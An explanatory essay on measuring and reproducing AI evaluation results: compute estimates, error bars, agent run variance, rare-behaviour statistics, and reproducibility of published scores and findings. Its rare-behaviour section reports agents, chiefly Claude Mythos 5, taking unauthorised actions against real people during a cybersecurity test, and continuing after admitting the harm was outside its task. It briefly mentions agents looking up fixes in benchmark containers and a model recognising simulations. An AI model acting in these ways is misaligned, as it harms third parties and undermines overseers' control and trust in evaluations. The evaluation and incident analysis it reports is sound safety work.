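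### Estimating a closed recipe from the outside

The DAPO team at least had DeepSeek's algorithm and starting model. Outsiders studying a closed model often have to guess even how much computing went into it. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports similar remarks from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons.

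One outside estimate shows how much depends on the assumptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user Vladimir_Nesov revised an earlier guess about Claude Opus 4.x after Anthropic's announcement. The old guess was 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens for each of them. The new one is 450 billion and 60. With the formula from earlier, these give

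6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

Nesov's estimate fell by a factor of four. He had partly relied on Anthropic's profit margins, and kept the new guess consistent with them by also assuming the chips run less efficiently when serving the model. The same public evidence can therefore fit very different recipes. The new guess may be wrong too, since Anthropic's statement covers "most" models and gives no figure for this one.

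Anthropic had earlier corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, according to a note of his that Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025. The company told Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not show the cost of any single training run.

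OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published how their pretraining loss has fallen over time, which gives outsiders another figure to check an estimate against. But a model can reach the same loss with more compute or a more efficient method, and pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

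## When is a difference between two results larger than the noise?

Suppose a developer publishes a score of 80% on GPQA-Diamond and an outsider measures 76%. Chance affects such scores because the benchmark's 198 questions are a small sample of all the questions someone could have written, and because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to handle both for language models, using methods that other sciences have long relied on. With *n* questions and *k* answers to each, the variance of the average score is

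variance = (B + W / k) / n

*B*, the between-question variance, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. *W*, the within-question variance, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the questions, where *p* is the model's chance of getting a given question right. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

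If the model answers each question once and gets either full marks or none, B + W is s(1 − s), where *s* is the score. This gives the formula used earlier for GPQA-Diamond, and at a score of 80% the standard error is 2.8 points. If two models both score about 80%, the standard error of the gap between them is √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 4.0 points, so the gap has to be about 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

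### More runs or more questions?

Repeating each question reduces only *W*, the variance within questions, and not *B*, the variance between them. In the GPQA-Diamond example, *B* + *W* is 0.16. Suppose that *B* is 0.10 and *W* is 0.06.

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 198 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 198 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 198 | unlimited | 2.2 |
| 396 | 1 | 2.0 |
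| 792 | 1 | 1.4 |

Asking 792 questions once costs about as much as asking 198 questions four times, but gives a much smaller standard error. A common mistake is to treat ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent results. That would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of the correct 2.3.

If the aim is to reproduce a score on exactly the same questions, *B* drops out of the calculation, because both testers face the same selection. The standard error is then √(0.06 / 198) = 1.7 points for a single run and 2.5 points for the gap between two runs. A gap at least as large as the 4 points between developer and outsider would arise by chance about one time in ten. If both had averaged ten runs, the standard error of the gap would be 0.8 points, and a 4-point gap would be strong evidence that their set-ups differed. Testers can therefore check whether a score is reproducible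 by adding runs, but they need more questions to support a claim that one model is better at science.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation within questions. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, a total of 1/4. With greedy decoding, at temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so *W* falls to zero but *B* rises to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps. Greedy decoding can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% with ordinary sampling and 75% with greedy decoding.

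### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them on each question instead of comparing only their totals. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out:

SE(gap) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × correlation × SE(A) × SE(B))

Suppose models A and B both get 144 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right and both get 24 wrong. Model A alone gets another 22 right, and model B alone gets 8. Their scores are 83.8% and 76.8%, a gap of 7.1 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of 4.0 points and could be chance. Comparing the models question by question takes into account the 0.54 correlation between their marks, which reduces the standard error to 2.7 points and makes the gap significant. The models differ on only 30 questions, and a 22–8 split would be unusual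 in 30 coin tosses.

Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require each model's result on every question. An outsider who has only a developer's total score must either run both models to use pairing or accept the wider margin of error.

Before running a test, an evaluator can also work out the smallest true gap that it would have an 80% chance of detecting. With *k* answers from each model, this is

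smallest gap = 2.8 × √((ω² + W(A) / k + W(B) / k) / n)

where ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The 2.8 here is 1.96 + 0.84, the multipliers for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. In Miller's example there are 198 questions, each model's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correlation between the two models is 0.5. One answer per question would detect a gap of 12.9 points and ten answers a gap of 6.8. Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 because the paper uses 1/9 for ω², but these assumptions give 1/12. Even unlimited runs would leave the smallest detectable gap at 5.7 points.

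### Related questions and leaderboards

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, or translate one question into several languages, so a model that gets one question wrong is likely to get the related ones wrong too. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlations within each group. If every group has *m* questions and any two in a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as the simple formula gives.

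Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

For MGSM, the two figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. Its 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, and DROP's 9,622 give only about as much as 1,000.

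Repeated attempts at one task also form a group, which matters for leaderboards of agents. The public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover 26 agents and 52,104 attempts, but only 89 tasks. Treating the attempts as independent makes the margins of error about half as wide as they should be. The correct method is to redraw the 89 tasks at random many times, keeping all the attempts at a task together, and measure how much the gap between two agents varies. By this method, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard are too close to tell apart. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all score between 62% and 67%.

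More attempts would do little to separate neighbouring agents on the leaderboard, because differences between tasks account for 50% to 80% of the variation in an agent's results, and each agent has already tried every task at least five times. Neighbours are the hardest pairs to separate. Of all 325 pairs, 77% differ by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. Readers can therefore use the leaderboard to tell strong agents from weak ones, but not to tell which of two neighbours is better.

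### How much agents vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between runs with the same set-up. They ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each model in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If two equally able agents each ran once, the gap between their scores would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs, and chance alone could produce these.

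Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. Qwen3-32B in a scaffold called R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.4 points at its recommended temperature of 0.6 and 1.8 at temperature 0. In the paper's own minimal scaffold, temperature 0 also lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for programming, from 31.4% at its usual temperature of 1.0 to 20.4%. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored about the same either way.

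Greedy decoding made runs diverge later. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in an agent's work. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a library for building websites. After 93 identical tokens, one run looked for the class in a single file, inserted the code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more than the overall score. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though every run began from the same state.

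The number of runs each agent needs follows from the standard deviation between runs, *s*, and the size of the improvement, *d*:

runs = 2 × 2.8² × s² / d²

When *s* is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance. This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies to which agent is better on SWE-bench Verified. How confidently we can say that the same agent would be better at other repairs also depends on the number of tasks.

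These figures may not carry over directly to the strongest closed agents. The scaffolds in the experiment kept the full history of each attempt, but many commercial scaffolds shorten it by compaction, which may add more variation.

### Reasoning gains that shrank

Small tests have both few questions and large differences between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues used such tests to re-examine several small open-weight models whose developers had reported better mathematical reasoning. The developers had tested their models under very different conditions. Some sampled one answer per problem and others sampled 64, and the limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

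The new tests used the same type of chip, software and scoring for every model, with settings suited to each. Each new score is the average of ten runs on AIME'24 or AIME'25, which have 30 problems each. The table shows some of the models that developers built by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

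| Model | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR had robust gains, of about 8 points on both tests.

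The ± figures apply to single runs. For the average of ten runs, R1-Distill's 4.8 points become a standard error of 1.5. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist under which authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it covers.

STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 times the standard error from repeated runs, which would normally count as significant. On AIME'25, the gain was only 1.7 points. The ten runs on AIME'24 had established only that the model was better on those 30 problems, not that it was better at competition mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as overfitting, meaning that the training suited the older test too closely. Chance differences between the problems in the two tests could also have contributed.

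Other gains were larger than the noise. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked solutions written by a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model its developers started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They tested only one trained copy of each model, so they didn't measure how much scores would vary if the training were repeated.

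### Average success and success on every try

Two models can have the same average score but very different reliability. Suppose one model always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 90% chance of solving each task. Both average 90%, but if each task is run four times, the first model solves 90% of tasks on all four runs and the second solves only about 66% (0.9⁴). In the variance formula, all of the first model's variation is between tasks and all of the second's is within them.

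Researchers call the probability of at least one success in *k* tries pass@k, and the probability of success in all *k* tries pass^k. If a model gives *c* correct answers in *m* attempts at a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *m*. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has an average of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include a success. Its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% all five times.

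Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The Google team tested 18 models and took six answers to each question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. On average, they got all 16 tries right (four at each question) in 85.8% of groups.

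If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of answering a question correctly on all 16 tries would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on a minority of questions. An average alone therefore can't show how reliable a model is, and an outsider who wants to reproduce a reliability figure needs repeated answers to each question.

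Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had got it wrong. The benchmark therefore over-represents questions that models get wrong, and the 85.8% doesn't estimate reliability on everyday requests. Four people each tried the original question in every group once. They were right 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions. Nobody tested whether one person would answer all 16 questions in a group correctly, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than models.

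### Rare behaviour

Some of the most important claims about a model concern things it rarely does, such as ignoring an explicit limit on its task. If a model does something in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An evaluator would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The usual standard error is useless when there are no cases, because √(0 × 1 / n) is zero however small the test. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

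(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a model doesn't misbehave in 100 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 such runs it could still be 0.3%. An outsider who sees no misbehavior in 50 runs therefore hasn't contradicted a developer who reported a rate of 2%. Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. Distinguishing a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs from one that does so in 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each.

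In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs of its closed model Claude Mythos 5. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%. The other models had one case in their 79 runs combined. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 took such action more often than the others as a group, but weak evidence that any one of the other models was safe, because a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of 14%.

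In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run from a point just before the model acted, to find out why it acted as it did. This was faster than running the whole challenge again. They edited information in the summary the model was using to keep track of its work, then let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses to its actions, so the replays could not affect anyone.

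Mythos 5 had often stated that the person it was targeting was part of the simulation, so it might have stopped if it had seen better evidence that the person was real. The replays tested this by adding up to 16 pieces of such evidence. After about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it carried on in every sample, even with all 16. Lack of evidence therefore does not explain the behaviour at that point. Adding an explicit instruction not to carry on made a large difference, reducing the behaviour to 3 samples out of 25, or 12%, with a range of about 4% to 30%.

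Replays can't show how often the behaviour would occur in new runs, because that also depends on how often a run reaches the same point:

overall rate = P(reaching the point) × P(acting once there)

If one run in 50 reached the point where the model could act, and the model then acted nine times out of ten, the overall rate would be 1.8%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 different simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Replays are informative only if the model behaves as it would outside a simulation. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated.

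## Do published scores and findings hold up when others rerun them?

Outsiders usually get close to the scores that developers publish for simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA-Diamond, the test of 198 science questions. It compared its own score with the published score for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

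| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between Epoch AI's scores and the developers' published scores is statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. Epoch AI found no evidence that developers inflated their scores by asking each question many times and submitting only the most common answer.

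The comparison would have missed small exaggerations, though. Epoch AI counted a gap as significant only if it exceeded 1.96 times its own standard error, a threshold of about 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 for Opus 4.1, so a developer could have added 2 or 3 points and still passed. A stricter check was possible because both sides used the same 198 questions. Six of the seven developers that published scores reported a higher one than Epoch AI measured, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. This is only weak evidence of bias, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

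Choosing one model per developer can also leave out larger mismatches. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. Epoch AI suspects the settings differed but could not work out how, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature.

Agreement on GPQA-Diamond is also becoming less informative as models approach full marks. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3%, which is about seven wrong answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%. Two testers could run such a model with quite different set-ups and still get nearly the same score.

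Agent benchmarks leave more room for disagreement. Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded developers' scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, but only 44 of the published scores fell within their 95% margin of error. If reproducing a score means getting the same one within error, the success rate is 67%, not 92%. Chance could explain some of the 22 misses, because the developers' scores also have errors. The misses don't suggest that developers generally exaggerate, since 17 of the published scores were lower than the rerun scores and only 5 were higher. Four of those five were on SWE-Bench Pro, where the original containers let agents look up the fix.

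### When the score belongs to another version

In one well-known case, outsiders could not match the score OpenAI published for its o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no available model had reached 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, measured about 10%.

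The news site BusinessGhana gives several likely reasons why Epoch AI's score was lower than the 25% people remembered from OpenAI's December results. OpenAI had probably tested a version that used more computing power than the one it released. Epoch AI's set-up probably differed too, and it used an updated set of problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. Outsiders could test only the released model, so they couldn't determine how much each difference mattered.

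Meta's Llama 4 caused a similar dispute the same month. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score near the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower when it was later tested on the leaderboard.

Maverick's GPQA-Diamond score, by contrast, was within 3 points of Epoch AI's result. A developer can therefore publish one score that outsiders can reproduce and another that they can't under the same model name. More runs or better statistics would not have helped anyone reproduce the o3 or Chatbot Arena figures, because the systems that produced them weren't available.

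### Recovering the set-up for gpt-oss

Even when the weights are public, an outsider may be unable to reproduce a score without knowing how the developer ran the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that nobody had independently reproduced the model's scores with tools by March 2026, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the tools nor the harness.

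Tools make a large difference to scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, at medium reasoning effort, scored 72.1% without tools and 90.4% with them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, OpenAI reported 62.4% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, but the model scored 26% on the public leaderboard.

Mavrin found a clue in the logs behind that leaderboard entry. The larger model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness did not offer one. This looked like a hallucination, but Mavrin suspected that the model had learned to use the tool during training, and set out to find any others:

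1. Mavrin took 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, gave them to gpt-oss-20b without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call.
2. Mavrin then asked the model directly what tools it had. It named more than 170, most of which it had made up.
3. To separate real tools from invented ones, Mavrin compared the names with the calls. The model mentioned print_tree, which lists the files in a folder, in 28% of its answers and called it 101 times. It mentioned delete_file in 9% and never called it.
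4. Finally, Mavrin made the model call each tool by name to find out what inputs it expected.

This left five tools, for running commands, listing files, searching them, opening them and editing them.

The message format was another obstacle. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, Harmony, which puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. Serving programs convert Harmony into the more common Chat Completions format. Mavrin suspected that this conversion distorts the model's output and therefore wrote a harness that reads and writes Harmony directly. The model called tools reliably when their definitions were in the system message, but not when they were in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts them.

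With these changes, the scores came out almost the same as OpenAI's:

| Benchmark | Reasoning effort | OpenAI (%) | Mavrin (%) | Mavrin's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Medium | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | Medium | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

The ranges are wide enough to hide a difference of a few points, so the match doesn't prove that Mavrin recovered OpenAI's exact set-up. At the high effort setting, Mavrin also repeated any SWE-bench attempt that ran out of context until the model gave a final answer, while OpenAI may have counted such attempts as failures. Mavrin blames the harness for the larger model's 36-point gap too, which is plausible, but Mavrin reran only the smaller model.

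A tester who uses a generic set-up can reach the wrong conclusion about a model. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) gave several models the same general prompts and reported that gpt-oss-20b scored 69% on the knowledge test MMLU, while the larger gpt-oss model scored 64%. It presented this as a surprising exception to the rule that larger models do better. In OpenAI's own results, the larger model scores higher, with 86% to 90% against 80% to 85% for the smaller one, depending on reasoning effort. The general prompts probably lowered the paper's scores. In the same comparison, they triggered a safety feature in another model, Llama 4 Scout, which then refused to answer.

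Mavrin could bypass the format conversion only because gpt-oss can run on a user's own computer. Users of a closed model have to send messages in a format the provider accepts.

### Research papers that used commercial models

Academic studies have held up much worse than developers' benchmark scores. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to provide usable code and data, and only 5 of those 18 could be run. Angermeir and colleagues did not fully reproduce any of the five.

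They ran each experiment up to 30 times, with a budget of $500 per study. From these runs they estimated a range that should contain 95% of results, and counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within that range.

| What the study tested | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs into other languages | 15 | Success fell from 79.9% to about 52% for Python, and from 85.5% to about 52% for Go |
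| Summarising code | 30 | No figure reproduced; the paper's new method did worse than the old one in two of three languages |
| Writing search patterns from a description | 30 | 5 of 26 figures reproduced, though some trends were the same |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 30 | About two-thirds of figures reproduced |
| Extracting structure from log files | 30 | 25 of 32 figures reproduced |

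The 95% rule is strict for stable measures and lenient for noisy ones. In the study of log files, one published score of 0.881 failed because the reruns gave 0.896 to 0.902, a difference few readers would care about. In the study of security flaws, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so almost any plausible figure would have passed. The drops of about 28 and 34 points in code translation and the reversed result in code summarising are more serious because they would change a reader's conclusions.

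Each of these failures could have come from the original work, the model or the reconstruction, so they do not show that the original papers were wrong. The code-translation paper specified only GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot. They also had to build their own environment for running the translated programs, which could have affected the results. The paper on search patterns named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the rerun used a later version.

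Most of the obstacles were unrelated to the models being closed. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment. Eight identified the model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, and only 50 gave the prompts. Among the 18 papers that had looked usable, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified software versions, each affecting six papers. Withdrawn models affected five papers and were the only problem specific to commercial models.

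Official badges did not help much. Half of the papers with an ACM badge for reusable materials did not meet the badge's requirements about a year after reviewers awarded it. The reviewers may have been too lenient, or the materials may have stopped working since. Angermeir and colleagues might have reproduced more studies if they had asked the original researchers for help. But they included papers from one of the conferences only if the papers had a badge, so their sample was probably better documented than usual.

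Papers that use hosted models can quickly become impossible to rerun. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* finished its measurements on June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of the fifteen models it originally named were no longer available through the service it used. One of the ten was the open-weight Gemma 3 12B, which researchers can still download and run, though not on the same serving software.

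### Findings that were true of older models

A different result on a rerun may mean that the original study had an error, or that the model has improved since. Only an error counts against the original paper. A finding about GPT-3.5 can remain correct even if no model on sale today behaves that way. However, when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the same Open-RS models, the reported improvements in reasoning disappeared, so those improvements were never reproducible.

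Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, studied the effect of newer models directly. They took 50 widely cited findings and repeated each experiment on a panel of 20 models, some closed and some open-weight, from eight developers. The models came out between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the model's release date. They then compared its strength on September 30, 2026 with the original:

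e = effect on the trend line / effect in the original paper

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, and an *e* of 0 means it is gone. A finding counts as expired when *e* is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. That finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations, although some models still do.

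| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; overlooking facts in the middle of a long text; giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Social biases; inventing the names of software packages; giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Preferring their own output when judging; praising what the user likes; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

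Most of the findings had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication. The expired findings mainly describe tasks that models failed at, which developers have an obvious reason to fix. Preferences and habits last longer. For example, models pick some random numbers more often than others, a habit that also lets outsiders identify a model from single-token answers. One expired finding reversed. Older models preferred abstracts written by AI, but the trend among newer models is in the opposite direction.

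The 44% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. It also applies to the trend, so a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers may be especially likely to fix famous failures. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 31% to 58%.

Queen and Zou also report reproduction checks. These matter because a weak effect in new models shows that a finding has expired only if the same experiment would have shown a strong effect in the original model. Otherwise, the weak effect could come from a faulty copy of the experiment rather than progress in the models. The panel cannot be used to check this for findings from 2023, because its oldest model dates from July 2024.

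A rerun can also reproduce one part of a finding but not another. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment in which language models decided legal cases. The main result held, as newer models still decided more like law students than professional judges. But about half of the models that could read the full case documents favoured the more sympathetic party, which the original model had never done. The original model was given only summaries because it could not process the full text, so the change might come from the longer input rather than the model.

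Readers also can't assume that a newer model will match an older score. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well successive models could rate whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the exact reference rating 42.7% of the time. Version 3.6 reached 48.3%, but versions 3.7 and 3.8 scored lower than 3.6. Angermeir and colleagues make the same point about the code-translation and code-summarising studies, where a later rerun gave lower scores on several tasks.

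### Old models in new papers

Models are often old by the time a study of them appears. Queen and Zou's *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 published evaluations and found that the median age of the models at publication was 474 days, or more than 15 months. In 2026, 68.7% of evaluations covered models that were at least a year old. Someone who reads a paper a year after publication may therefore be reading about a model that is more than two years old.

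In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) gives the example of an April 2026 article reporting that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The article tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledged this limitation. Turner recommends publishing a preprint before peer review, and suggests skipping peer review for results that would be out of date before the first round of revisions. Among evaluations published in 2024, the median model was 226 days old in preprints and 504 days old in journals.

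Others see the speed of development as a reason to keep peer review. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) quotes Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, who says that a new system can invalidate a result a week after publication. But he points out that AI companies spend their time producing models and leave much of the research to academics. Julia Powles of UCLA argues that this makes peer-reviewed studies necessary.

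A test of one model does not support a claim about generative AI in general, even on the day it is published, so faster publication would not have solved the problem in Turner's example. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes a remedy that does not depend on publication speed. It distinguishes a dated result about a particular system, which stays true, from a present-tense claim such as "Large language models achieve 68%", which the next release can make false. It recommends that researchers name the system and date the claim, note any changes to the model when a journal accepts the paper, and retest the claims most likely to have changed. They should add the new results as a separate version and leave the old ones in place. These steps matter less for some findings than for others. A ranking of models can change with one release, but a finding about whether students trust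 AI may remain useful for years.

### Should researchers use closed models at all?

The disagreement is sharpest over studies that could have used an open-weight model. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, calls on psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case, and argues that how open a model must be depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

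| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes |

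The "only in principle" entries reflect three problems. Providers can change or withdraw a model, so a result may not apply to later requests. Researchers can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from another part of the system, such as a hidden system prompt, a filter or a search tool. They also can't get some of the information they need from closed models.

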